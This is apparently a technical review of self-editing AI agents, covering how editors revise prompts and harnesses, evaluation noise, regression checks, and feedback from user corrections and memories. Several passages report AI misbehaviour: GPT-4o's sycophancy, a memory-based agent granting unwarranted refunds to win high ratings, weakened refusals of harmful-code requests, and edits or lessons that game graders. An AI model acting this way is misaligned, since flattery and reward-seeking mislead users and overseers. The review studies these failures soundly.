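DGM's editor works from somewhat indirect information about the failure. A controlled study by He gave the editor the failed question, the agent's response and the correct answer. The agent, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, edited its own short list of instructions. On 180 reasoning questions in six categories, it began with 143 right and 37 wrong.

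This time the edits clearly targeted the failure the editor had seen. Of 27 working revisions, 14 corrected the answer to that question, compared with 7.6 expected if it were no more likely to be fixed than the others. But accuracy fell by 19.0 points on average, because the average revision fixed about 10 answers and broke about 44. Only four revisions improved accuracy.

When an agent is already right most of the time, an edit can break many more answers than it can repair. With 37 failures and 143 correct answers, an edit that repairs 28% of the failures, the average here, must break no more than about 7% of the correct answers to avoid a net loss. These edits broke 31%. More than half of the broken answers failed because the response ran into the length limit, used the wrong format or had no answer line. The original instructions included a sentence asking for short reasoning and a final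 line in a set format. Revisions that kept this sentence lost 4.9 points, and those that rewrote it lost 26.0. More lenient scoring with a higher length limit reduced the average loss from 19.0 to 9.8 points, so the damage was only partly due to format and length.

Giving the editor a failed question was still better than giving it none. Three revisions written without an example of failure lost 35.4 points on average, and six whose editor was given only the name of a weak category lost 38.4. These groups are small, but they suggest that rewriting the instructions caused the harm and that including a real failure limited it.

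The outcome was different when the instructions contained faults. He added three bad rules: to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, to write counts in words, and to answer navigation questions in a non-standard form. The agent ignored the navigation rule, but the other two helped lower accuracy to 53.3%. Edits based on a failure raised accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 improved it. They repaired about 21 answers and broke about 11. They also repaired other failures in the same category 21.1 points more often than failures elsewhere. The study could not detect this effect with the clean instructions.

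### Blaming the agent for ignoring a rule it had followed

The editor never recognised a rule as wrong, even in its 18 diagnoses of failures that the planted rules had caused. Six of these diagnoses concerned rounding. In five of the six, the editor concluded that the agent had rounded when it shouldn't have, and restricted the rule to questions that ask for rounding. After each of these edits, the agent answered the failed question correctly.

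The other 12 concerned the rule about writing numbers in words. The agent had counted correctly and answered "five", as the rule required, but the grader expected "5". In six cases, the diagnosis was that the agent had not followed the rule. One diagnosis was that the agent "failed to follow the playbook's specific rule for counting questions" (the playbook is the list of instructions). None of the 12 edits fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

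The editor was given the rule, the response and the correct answer, which were enough to reveal the conflict. It seems to have treated the instructions as correct and any failure as a departure from them. In a self-editing loop, this error can compound, because each new failure looks like a reason to strengthen the rule that caused it. The prompt had told the editor to keep the rules about answer format, which might explain why it didn't fix the rule, but when He relaxed that instruction, only one of 11 new edits did so. This evidence is exploratory, since one coder classified the diagnoses, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that coder was He or an AI assistant.

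### Does relevant feedback help on new questions?

A follow-up study kept the target question fixed and showed the editor either that question, another failure from the same category, or a failure from a different category. It also measured accuracy on 240 held-out questions. The analysis plan was written before the data were collected. With Qwen3-4B, the repair rate for the target question was 20.0 points higher when the editor saw that question than when it saw another failure from the same category (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). With Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size from another family, the difference was 6.7 points, and the interval includes zero (−0.6 to 14.0).

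These figures combine edits to all the instructions with edits to a single part. The next table covers the edits that could change everything.

| Failure the editor saw | Qwen3-4B, target repaired | Qwen3-4B, held-out change | Phi-4-mini, target repaired | Phi-4-mini, held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 60% | +1.3 | 28% | +2.1 |
| Same category | 47% | +1.4 | 18% | +1.2 |
| Different category | 26% | +1.0 | 26% | +2.2 |

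For Qwen3-4B, the relevant failure more than doubled the repair rate compared with a failure from a different category, but the two had almost the same effect on new questions. The model learned from the relevant failure, but most of what it learned applied only to that question. Losses were much smaller than in the earlier study, perhaps because the editor could no longer change the sentence about answer format.

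Relevance mattered more for an agent that answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs. Its failures within one type of task often had the same cause, such as a helper function that read only the first page of a customer's orders, so another failure of the same type was as useful to the editor as the target itself. A failure of a different type was much less useful. When the editor also knew which function to change, relevant failures raised held-out accuracy by 11.2 points and failures of a different type raised it by 6.6.

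### Prompt optimisation with wrong answers

If most of what an editor learns from a failure applies only to that failure, accurate feedback may matter less than one would expect. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying. In some runs, they gave the editor a deliberately false answer to each training question, and it had to improve the prompt from those answers.

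Wrong labels did not significantly reduce test accuracy on any of the three tasks, and ten passes through wrongly labelled examples did not teach the model the wrong answers. The statistical test had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) in runs that adopted every new prompt without a check. It had only a 12% chance in runs that selected prompts on a validation set, so it could have missed a substantial effect in those runs.

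Melcer's team think that the optimiser mostly finds general advice, such as to reason step by step, to keep answers short enough to fit the limit, or not to give up too soon. Such advice hardly depends on the answer to any one question. The examples still help, because they show what the tasks look like and how the model responds. On the arithmetic and the puzzles, an editor that tried to improve the prompt without examples did worse than one with feedback.

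One of the best puzzle prompts owed its success to a mistake. Some of the puzzles are unsolvable, so the right answer is "unknown", but the model gave this answer far too often. A second model, which graded the answers, wrongly claimed that one of the unsolvable puzzles had a definite solution. The editor then added a forceful instruction that these puzzles always have definite answers. This is false, but it raised the score because the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". The same instruction would lower the score on a set with many unsolvable puzzles.

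False labels may do more damage when the system uses them to choose which prompt to keep. On arithmetic, runs that also used wrong labels to select prompts did worse than runs that used correct labels for selection. This is weak evidence because there were only five runs of each kind, but it fits the DGM simulation, in which all progress comes from selection.

### Training an editor on the results of its edits

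All these editors were general-purpose models that had never learned from the consequences of their edits. Shao and colleagues trained Harness-R1, an editor with nine billion parameters, on the consequences of its edits. It edits the harness of a separate agent whose weights stay fixed. It reads a batch of failures and writes code that can add advice, block or replace an action before it takes effect, or help the agent recover afterwards.

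The editor first learned to imitate about 900 successful edits by GPT-5.5. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote eight edits in response to the failures in each batch of tasks. The agent reran the whole batch with each edit, including the tasks it had already solved, and the reward was the edit's measured gain on that batch. An edit that repaired three tasks and broke four therefore earned a negative reward, even if its diagnosis was sensible. Training made the editor more likely to write the edits that outperformed the other seven.

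Harness-R1 raised the agent's average success rate from 44.3% to 53.6% across three benchmarks covering online shopping, simulated household tasks and database queries. The agent reached 48.8% with the best untrained editor, GLM-5.2, and 46.4% with an editor trained only to imitate GPT-5.5. In the case studies, the agent reran the tasks whose failures the editor had read, so gains measured this way may come partly from fitting to those tasks.

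A further test removed that problem. Each editor saw ten failures per benchmark and wrote one edit, which the agent used on 1,270 other tasks. Harness-R1's edits raised the success rate by an average of 8.9 points over three repetitions, with a gain in each. Edits from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B lowered it by 4.3 points, and those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowered it by 0.4, although three of DeepSeek's nine edits were invalid and were counted as no change.

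One narrow edit helped the shopping agent, which often bought a suitable product before choosing the colour or size the customer had asked for. Harness-R1 added a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had selected the required options, and the number of fully correct purchases in that batch rose from two to five out of ten. Like the faulty functions in the database experiment, these premature purchases were a recurring cause of failure that the editor could change.

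Failures can therefore support edits that work on new tasks, at least for an editor with this training. It is less clear how much Harness-R1 learns from the failures it is shown. Its training tasks came from the same three environments as the test tasks, so it may have learned which checks usually help in each environment. It also wrote useful edits for 20 agents built on models that were not used in its training, but again in the same environments. Giving it failures from the wrong category, as in He's follow-up study, would test how much the traces contribute.

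## When does a drop in an evaluation score mean that the system got worse?

A drop of two or three points on a few dozen tasks is weak evidence that an edit did harm, because scores vary that much when nothing has changed. The evidence is strong if the drop clearly exceeds this normal variation, or if the same tasks keep failing when rerun. A self-editing system that cannot distinguish real declines from noise will discard useful edits and keep harmful ones.

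### Rerunning an unchanged agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words), ten times each. The best and worst runs of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. An unchanged agent's score will therefore drop by two points or more from one run to the next about one time in six.

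A temperature of zero should make the model always choose the most likely token, but the scores varied just as much. Rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce small differences, which then grow. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one agent searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first agent put its code in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

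Web agents' scores also vary between runs of the same agent. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged agent three times on 180 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, and its best and worst scores differed by 4.4 percentage points, or eight tasks. The gap widened to 7.8 points when the agent used one kind of memory that it had written itself.

Most of this variation comes from borderline tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent ran through 32 test scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had deliberately chosen a somewhat unreliable model. Results vary less on short questions. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following tasks, one result changed, whereas editing the prompt changed ten.

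DGM evaluated each agent only once, so the noise in its scores can only be estimated. One estimate uses the run without an archive, where the difference between a parent's score and its child's had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The edits may have caused some of this variation, so 3.3 points is an upper limit on the noise in these differences for that run.

### Machines, networks and broken tasks

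The computer that runs the test also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

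Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. With three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

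Some regressions therefore depend on the machine. An edit that tells an agent to install a standard set of data-analysis packages may help on a large machine, but on a small one the agent can run out of memory before it writes any code, as some models did on one Terminal-Bench task. The edit has then made the system worse, but only under that memory limit. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below three points unless the test settings are documented and matched.

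Tasks can also break. Terminal-Bench (2026) explains the 28 repairs in version 2.1. Nine tasks relied on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark was built, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that contradicted their tests, such as one that asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for the output of a different database system. After the repairs, the same agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, scored 12.1 points higher. A later release, Terminal-Bench 4.0, fixed another 19 tasks that were unreliable or badly specified.

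These faults affect the scores much more than the ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the old and repaired versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958. A loop therefore avoids most of the problem if it tests the incumbent and the candidate on the same version, at the same time and on the same kind of machine. An earlier section described keeping the incumbent's first score as a possible protection against noise, but this is safe only while these conditions stay the same.

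Testing the system under the same conditions before and after an edit does not help when a test rejects correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests check for details that the instructions never mention. If an edit leads the agent from a solution that has those details to a correct one that lacks them, the score drops even though the agent did not get worse.

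### Changes in wording

Every edit to a prompt changes both its meaning and the exact sequence of tokens that the model reads. To measure the effect of the tokens alone, He made ten variants of each starting prompt that differed only in whitespace. On 240 questions, these variants changed the score of Phi-4-mini by between −1.7 and +4.2 points, and that of Qwen3-4B by between −0.4 and +1.7.

Repeating the test would not remove this effect. When He reran identical prompts on 180 questions, 178 results stayed the same, so a variant that loses four questions will probably lose most of them again. That repeated loss is not evidence against the rule that the edit added. To test the rule, a loop would have to try it in several wordings and compare the averages.

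### How many tasks does a regression check need?

With 10% of tasks discordant (v ≈ 0.1), the formula √(v/n) gives a standard error of about 4 points for 64 tasks. To find how many tasks are needed to detect a true loss of δ, the standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts to language models, becomes

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² · v / δ².

For a check that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, z₂ is 0.84. Detecting a loss of 2 points then takes about 1,540 tasks. With 64 tasks, the loss has to be nearly 10 points for the same chance of detection.

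The number of tasks needed depends on how many results the edit changes, as well as on the test set. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a given difference in score is easier to detect between two systems whose results rarely differ. The same check needs about 380 tasks for an edit that changes 2.5% of results, and about 3,500 for a typical DGM edit, which changes 22%.

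The formula also assumes a paired comparison, meaning that both configurations attempt the same tasks and the loop compares their results task by task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this because it makes the test more sensitive without extra computation. If both configurations solve half the tasks, ignoring the pairing raises the variance from 0.1/n to 0.5/n, so the check needs five times as many tasks.

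Repeated runs can partly substitute for more tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the stricter two-sided 5% level, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent on all 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. But these runs only measure performance on those 500 tasks. In Miller's example, which also counts the error from task selection, going from one to ten answers per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. If all the error came from the model's variability, the smallest detectable difference would have fallen to about 4 points.

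### Reverting a good change and keeping a bad one

A regression check can mistakenly revert a change that helped or keep one that did harm. The table gives the approximate chance of each error for changes whose true effect is 2 points, again with 10% of tasks discordant.

| Tasks | When the loop reverts a change | Reverts a change that gains 2 points | Keeps a change that costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
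| 64 | After any drop | 24% | 38% |
| 64 | Only after a statistically significant drop | 1% | 90% |
| 1,540 | After any drop | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1,540 | Only after a statistically significant drop | under 1% | 20% |

With 64 tasks, a significant drop means a net loss of at least five. A developer who waits for one will almost never revert a good change, but will keep nearly every bad one of this size. Finding no significant regression is therefore almost no evidence that a change is harmless. *AgentAssay* (2026) addresses this by allowing a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. A change passes only if the test found no significant loss and was large enough to detect one that matters. If the test found no significant loss but was too small to detect one that matters, the verdict is inconclusive.

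Whether a drop means that the system got worse also depends on how good the edits usually are. Suppose that one edit in four improves the system by 2 points and the other three each make it 2 points worse, which is within the range that Hu and Tang found for small models. On 64 tasks, an edit followed by a drop has about an 89% chance of being harmful, but an edit with no drop still has about a 60% chance. In such a loop, a drop is fairly reliable evidence of harm, and the greater risk is keeping a harmful edit because the score didn't drop.

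### What a stable average can hide

The typical DGM edit repaired seven of the 58 tasks and broke six, which changed 13 results but raised the score by less than two points. The agent got worse for anyone who relied on it for the six broken tasks.

Some of the 13 changes were due to chance. If C results flip at random, the net change has a standard deviation of about √C tasks. The upper limit of 3.3 points from He is about 1.9 tasks out of 58, which is the standard deviation that roughly four random flips would produce. Most of the changes therefore probably came from the edit. This assumes that the noise was similar across runs, but it may have been greater in the main run, where the stronger agents probably had more borderline tasks.

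Prompt edits show the same pattern. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, an edited prompt corrected the answers to 31 of 393 exam questions and made 23 right answers wrong. If those 54 changes had been random, a net change of about eight would be typical. In five of their nine settings, the number of changed results was at least five times the net change.

When the editor was told which results its previous edit had repaired or broken, its next edits changed 3.1 of 25 results per round instead of 5.2. Accuracy on the test questions still fell by more than five points with or without this information.

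Adding to a harness can lower performance even when the existing parts stay the same. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) adds tools, written skills or specialist agents in stages and then retests earlier tasks. Performance on those tasks can fall even though the model is unchanged, because it has more options to choose from. The largest loss on the benchmark's retention measure was 34.7%, after specialist agents were added.

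When some tasks are unreliable, a rule that rejects any edit that breaks a task the current version solved would reject almost every edit. Suppose ten of 64 tasks pass half the time at random and the rest always have the same result. For each of the ten, there is a one in four chance that the first run passes and the second fails. An unchanged agent would therefore appear to break at least one task about 94% of the time.

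A better check is to rerun the lost tasks several times with both configurations and ignore the original results, which are biased because the tasks were chosen for a pass followed by a failure. If the incumbent then passes a task five times out of five and the candidate never passes it, the loss is almost certainly real.

### How Self-Harness checks for regressions

Self-Harness, which Zhang and colleagues (a different team from DGM's) presented in June 2026, builds a regression test into the loop. The same model does the tasks and edits its own harness. Self-Harness divides the tasks into a "held-in" split and a "held-out" split. When editing, the model sees failures from the held-in split but never sees traces from the held-out split.

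Each round has three steps:

1. **Finding weaknesses.** The system runs the current harness and labels each held-in failure with what the grader rejected, which habit of the agent was involved, and how that habit contributed. It groups failures whose labels match exactly, so that two timeouts with different causes stay apart.
2. **Proposing edits.** The model reads the largest and most fixable groups, along with behaviour worth preserving and a summary of earlier attempts. It writes several different edits, each aimed at one weakness and limited to the part of the harness it needs to change.
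3. **Testing.** Every candidate attempts both splits, normally twice per task. The system accepts an edit if the number of passes falls on neither split and rises on at least one. It merges all compatible accepted edits into the next harness.

With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the accepted edits added an instruction to create the required output file early, corrected the format of image references, and interrupted the agent after 50 tool calls to make it change its approach. Zhang's team also reduced noise at the source by removing tasks that depended on unstable websites, keeping local copies of slow downloads, and holding the network speed constant.

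All nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both splits. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed on the "held-out" split before and after. AppWorld, the third benchmark, tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps.

| Benchmark | Tasks in the split | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
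| SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | 90 | 45.6 → 55.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

As Wei and colleagues observed, the "held-out" split is in effect part of the selection set. Hiding its traces prevents the editor from copying answers, but the loop can still choose edits that scored well on those tasks by luck. The measured gains are therefore the kind that the winner's curse inflates. No accepted edit lowered the score on either split, but this is not an independent finding, because the rule rejects any edit that does.

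The rule is still stricter than greedy acceptance, although not by much with so few tasks. Suppose that 10% of attempts on the Terminal-Bench set (43 tasks in one split, 21 in the other) come out differently after an edit, and that the edit has the same true effect on both splits. The chances of acceptance are then roughly these:

| True effect of the edit | Accepted if total passes rise | Accepted by Self-Harness's rule |
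|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 20% | 13% |
| None | 44% | 31% |
| +2 points | 72% | 56% |

Requiring that the score not fall on either split blocks about a third of the harmful edits that would otherwise be accepted, but also rejects more of the useful ones. Merging adds a further risk because the published algorithm adopts the merged harness without first testing the edits together.

The real share of the reported gain probably varies a great deal between the nine cases. GLM-5's improvement on SWE-bench Verified is one extra pass in 66 attempts and could easily be chance. MiniMax's rise from 40.5% to 61.9% is nine extra passes in 42. Its standard error is at least 6 points even if the two attempts at each task count as independent, so some real improvement on these tasks is likely, but its size is very uncertain. MiniMax's gain on the 43 held-in tasks was only 7 points. A small split used in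 selecting the edits can show a large gain by luck, although Zhang and colleagues take the gains on both splits as a sign that the edits address reusable weaknesses.

The AppWorld results are much stronger, with GLM-5 passing 66 more of its 180 attempts, far more than noise or selection could plausibly produce. The edits in its final harness consist of two general rules, one that made the agent read every page of a list before acting and one that stopped it from adding a written answer when the task only asked for an action. The faults these rules correct would affect many similar tasks, so much of the gain should carry over to new ones. To measure how much, Zhang's team would need a third set of tasks that played no part in accepting edits. Wang and colleagues used 34 such tasks to test a different harness editor and found no average gain.

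## How reliable are users' corrections and the system's own memories as feedback?

Self-Harness had a grader for every task, but a billing assistant in daily use has to learn from customers' corrections and from notes about its own past cases. Corrections often point to real problems, but they also reflect what customers want, misunderstand or happen to notice. Notes can mislead even when the system knows for certain whether it succeeded. In a large test on web tasks, agents that wrote lessons for themselves often did worse than agents without a memory when the tasks came in random order. However, a different system improved a good deal by studying its past attempts without any correct answers, so results depend heavily on how a system turns experience into edits.

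### How a comment becomes a rule

A system can add a correction to its configuration as a standing instruction, a memory or a test. An instruction affects every later task, while a memory affects only the tasks for which the system retrieves it. A test affects answers indirectly, by influencing which later edits the system keeps.

The improvement loop that OpenAI published in May 2026 turns comments into tests. Its example agent reviews the documents of a fictional software company for a possible buyer. The loop runs like this:

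1. The agent answers five questions, and the system saves the traces.
2. A reviewer comments on each answer, listing points it must make and claims it must avoid. In the example, these comments are written in advance. A model adds its own observations.
3. A model turns the comments and observations into five tests, which can combine a search for fixed phrases with a written standard that another model applies.
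4. The tests score the five saved answers.
5. HALO, a program that analyses traces, reads all of this and writes a ranked list of changes for Codex to make.

Developers can approve each stage or let the loop run unattended all the way to deployment.

One of the example comments mistakenly asks the agent to name "rising burn" as a financing risk, where burn is the cash the company loses each month. The documents give only one figure, $2.9 million a month, so they don't show whether burn is rising. The agent's written summary doesn't claim that it is. The generated test still requires an answer to call the burn "material/rising", and HALO recommends adding all five tests to the permanent regression suite. The wording is loose enough for a correct answer to pass, as the agent's did, but an editor that reads the test could tell the agent to report a rise without evidence.

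All five tests passed, but this is little evidence of their quality because a model wrote them after reading the same answers. OpenAI advises experts to check that generated tests are accurate and representative before relying on them.

### Why corrections mislead

Even if every customer is honest, the corrections the system receives are a skewed sample. Suppose the billing assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Customers object to 5% of the right answers, mostly because they dislike what they were told, and to 20% of the wrong ones, since most wrong answers look plausible. The assistant therefore receives 45 mistaken corrections and 20 justified ones. If it adopts them all, 69% of its changes will replace a right answer with a wrong one. The other 80 wrong answers go unreported.

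Corrections also become less reliable as the assistant improves. If customers' behaviour doesn't change, the share of corrections that are mistaken rises from 50% when the assistant is right 80% of the time to 83% when it is right 95% of the time. Waiting until several customers make the same correction would filter out careless mistakes, but not mistaken corrections that serve a shared interest, because everyone whose refund the assistant rightly refused has the same reason to object.

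Some corrections are right for one customer but wrong as a general rule. For example, if a business customer asks for prices without VAT and the assistant stores this as "Quote prices without VAT", private customers will see prices that are too low. The tax-drafting system described earlier relies on human review to catch such cases.

HALO's first recommendation, a ledger of "canonical facts" and rules about which sources to trust, carries a similar risk. A rule that the finance department's figures outrank the board's presentation could help with other companies, but the fact that cash will run out in 11 months applies only to this company and would be an error in the next company's review.

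### The GPT-4o rollback

Approval is a particularly tempting signal to optimise because users give it freely and it often tracks quality. The best-known case of overoptimising it involved training a model's weights, not a system editing its own configuration. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

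According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

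OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check because it also measured approval, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A self-editing system has the same weakness if it uses ratings both to propose edits and to decide which to keep.

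The rollout finished on 25 April, and by 27 April the sycophancy was clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and it began restoring the old model the next day. A prompt edit can presumably cause sycophancy as well as reduce it, so a system that rewrites its own instructions could become sycophantic without any training. OpenAI also found that stored memories about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

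### Memories that learn to please

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent can learn from its memory to seek approval while its weights stay fixed. The agents stored each past action with the feedback it received, and looked up similar cases when a new request arrived.

In a simulation of customer service, one agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then made many more unsafe choices at round 60. Between those rounds, according to the logs, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. If the researchers read the logs correctly, a single rating was enough to cause the increase in unsafe choices. The size of the increase is uncertain because they tested the agent on only ten questions every ten rounds.

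A larger experiment used 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a memory of past actions and feedback, then a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one medical case, the agent offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Seven leading models of the time made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average, but made none without the memory.

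The researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut look successful, so the result measures how readily models follow bad precedents, not how often agents acquire them. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves lowered the unsafe share to 51.4%, so such an instruction helps but is far from eliminating the effect.

Memories can do harm even when nobody gives misleading feedback. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A longer prompt alone might weaken a model's refusals, so it would be useful to repeat the test with equally long notes on an unrelated subject.

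### Lessons from past web tasks

Ye and colleagues tested two established ways for web agents to learn from experience. Agent Workflow Memory summarises successful attempts as short procedures and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank writes up to three general lessons after each attempt, successful or not, and retrieves the most relevant ones for later tasks. In the main experiments, GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories.

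Earlier work had often let a model judge whether an attempt succeeded. Ye's team found these judgments noisy and used the benchmark's own result instead. Any harm in their experiments therefore occurred with better feedback than most deployed agents would have.

Each method ran three times in the benchmark's default task order and three times in each of two random orders. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Task order makes no difference for the agent without a memory, because it treats every task separately.

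| Agent | WebArena, default order | WebArena, shuffled orders | VisualWebArena, default order | VisualWebArena, shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | – | 54.9 | – |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 and 49.8 | 54.5 | 52.4 and 52.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 and 50.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 and 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default order and lost about 4.5 in the shuffled orders. The gain could be due to chance (p = 0.23), and it was still not significant after three more runs (p = 0.07). On VisualWebArena, whose tasks also require the agent to interpret images, ReasoningBank lost nothing when the order changed. The harm therefore depends on the method and the tasks.

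The default order may help because it tends to start with easy tasks. In parts of the benchmarks, the agent without a memory solves about three quarters of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of the later ones. An agent that learns in this order can collect sound lessons before it meets hard tasks, but real users don't arrange their requests by difficulty. Lessons from early failures cannot fully explain the losses when tasks are shuffled, since Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes and lost at least as much.

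Memory also made results less predictable. It increased the variation in scores between runs in 17 of 24 combinations of method and task type, and by more than half in 11 of them. On map tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 8.3 points with ReasoningBank and 2.8 without a memory. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and the pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased variation in seven of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is about what chance would produce. The effect of task order was more consistent across models. When the tasks were shuffled, both of these models also scored lower with a memory than without one.

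### How a true result can teach a false lesson

The benchmark's result shows whether the agent succeeded, but the model that writes the lesson has to explain why, and it may lack the information to do so correctly. Ye and colleagues found many lessons recommending that the agent use a website's API, a programming interface for requesting data directly. The agent could only operate a browser, but nobody had told the model writing the lessons. Other lessons recommended asking the user for confirmation. No user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

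Ambiguous tasks led agents to draw irrelevant lessons. One request to a shopping agent read "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The expected response was to find a mouth guard in the shop. The agent gave medical advice instead, failed the task, and concluded that it should ask about a patient's symptoms and medical history before offering guidance.

In another case, the grader rejected a correct answer. The agent was asked how much a customer had spent on a certain day, and it answered $0.00. The grader was looking for "0" and did not accept "0.00". The agent had no way to understand the failure, and it recorded that it should check whether the customer had bought things through other accounts.

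A success can be just as misleading. When a map website failed to display a route, the agent multiplied the straight-line distance between an airport and a university by 1.3 and estimated the driving time from that. The grader only checked for the word "yes", so the answer passed, and the agent stored the method as a reliable fallback. Whether this lesson appeared in a run was partly luck. The earlier it appeared, the more often the agent retrieved it later, which is one way small random differences could grow into large ones.

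Ye and colleagues tried to repair the notes by giving the model that wrote them more information. It received the scoring criteria after each task, error messages from failed clicks, and instructions to record how sites work and avoid advice about APIs or user confirmation. With all three additions, ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other. The team reports that this recovered 31% of the loss, though the published scores imply about 44% if the loss is measured against the agent without a memory. The agent still scored lower than it did without a memory, and the rest of the loss remains unexplained.

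### Learning from past attempts without correct answers

*Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with even less outside feedback. Its method, Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), has no access to correct answers, test results or users' ratings. GPT-5.5 does the tasks, diagnoses the problems, edits the harness and judges the result.

A round works as follows:

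1. The model rates the difficulty of past tasks from their traces. RHO picks ten that are hard but different from one another.
2. The agent attempts each of the ten three more times. The model checks every attempt for false assumptions, misused tools and stopping too early, and it looks for contradictions between attempts at the same task.
3. Working from these diagnoses, the model writes three candidate harnesses, which can include new tools as well as instructions.
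4. Each candidate attempts the ten tasks. For each task, the model compares the new attempt with one made using the original harness and gives a score from −10 to 10.
5. The candidate with the highest average score replaces the original if that average is above zero.

Contradictions can reveal errors even when nobody knows the correct answer, because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. They cannot reveal an error that every attempt shares. If the billing assistant wrongly promises a refund within 30 days in all three attempts, comparing the attempts will not expose the mistake.

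Pan's team measured the results on tasks that RHO had not used. The scores in the table are the percentages of those tasks solved. "Raw attempts" means that the editor read the traces directly, without the diagnoses.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Original harness | Edited from raw attempts | RHO's chosen harness | Average of RHO's three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 59 | 60 | 78 | 79 |
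| Terminal-Bench 2 | 59 | 71 | 75 | 76 | 74 |
| GAIA-2 | 100 | 29 | 29 | 37 | 34 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, is too large to be ordinary noise, since the typical error would be about 5.5 points even if a third of the individual results had changed. The winner's curse doesn't inflate the gain either, because the held-out tasks weren't used to choose the candidate. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only three tasks and could easily be chance. The result on GAIA-2, which tests agents in simulated everyday apps, falls in between.

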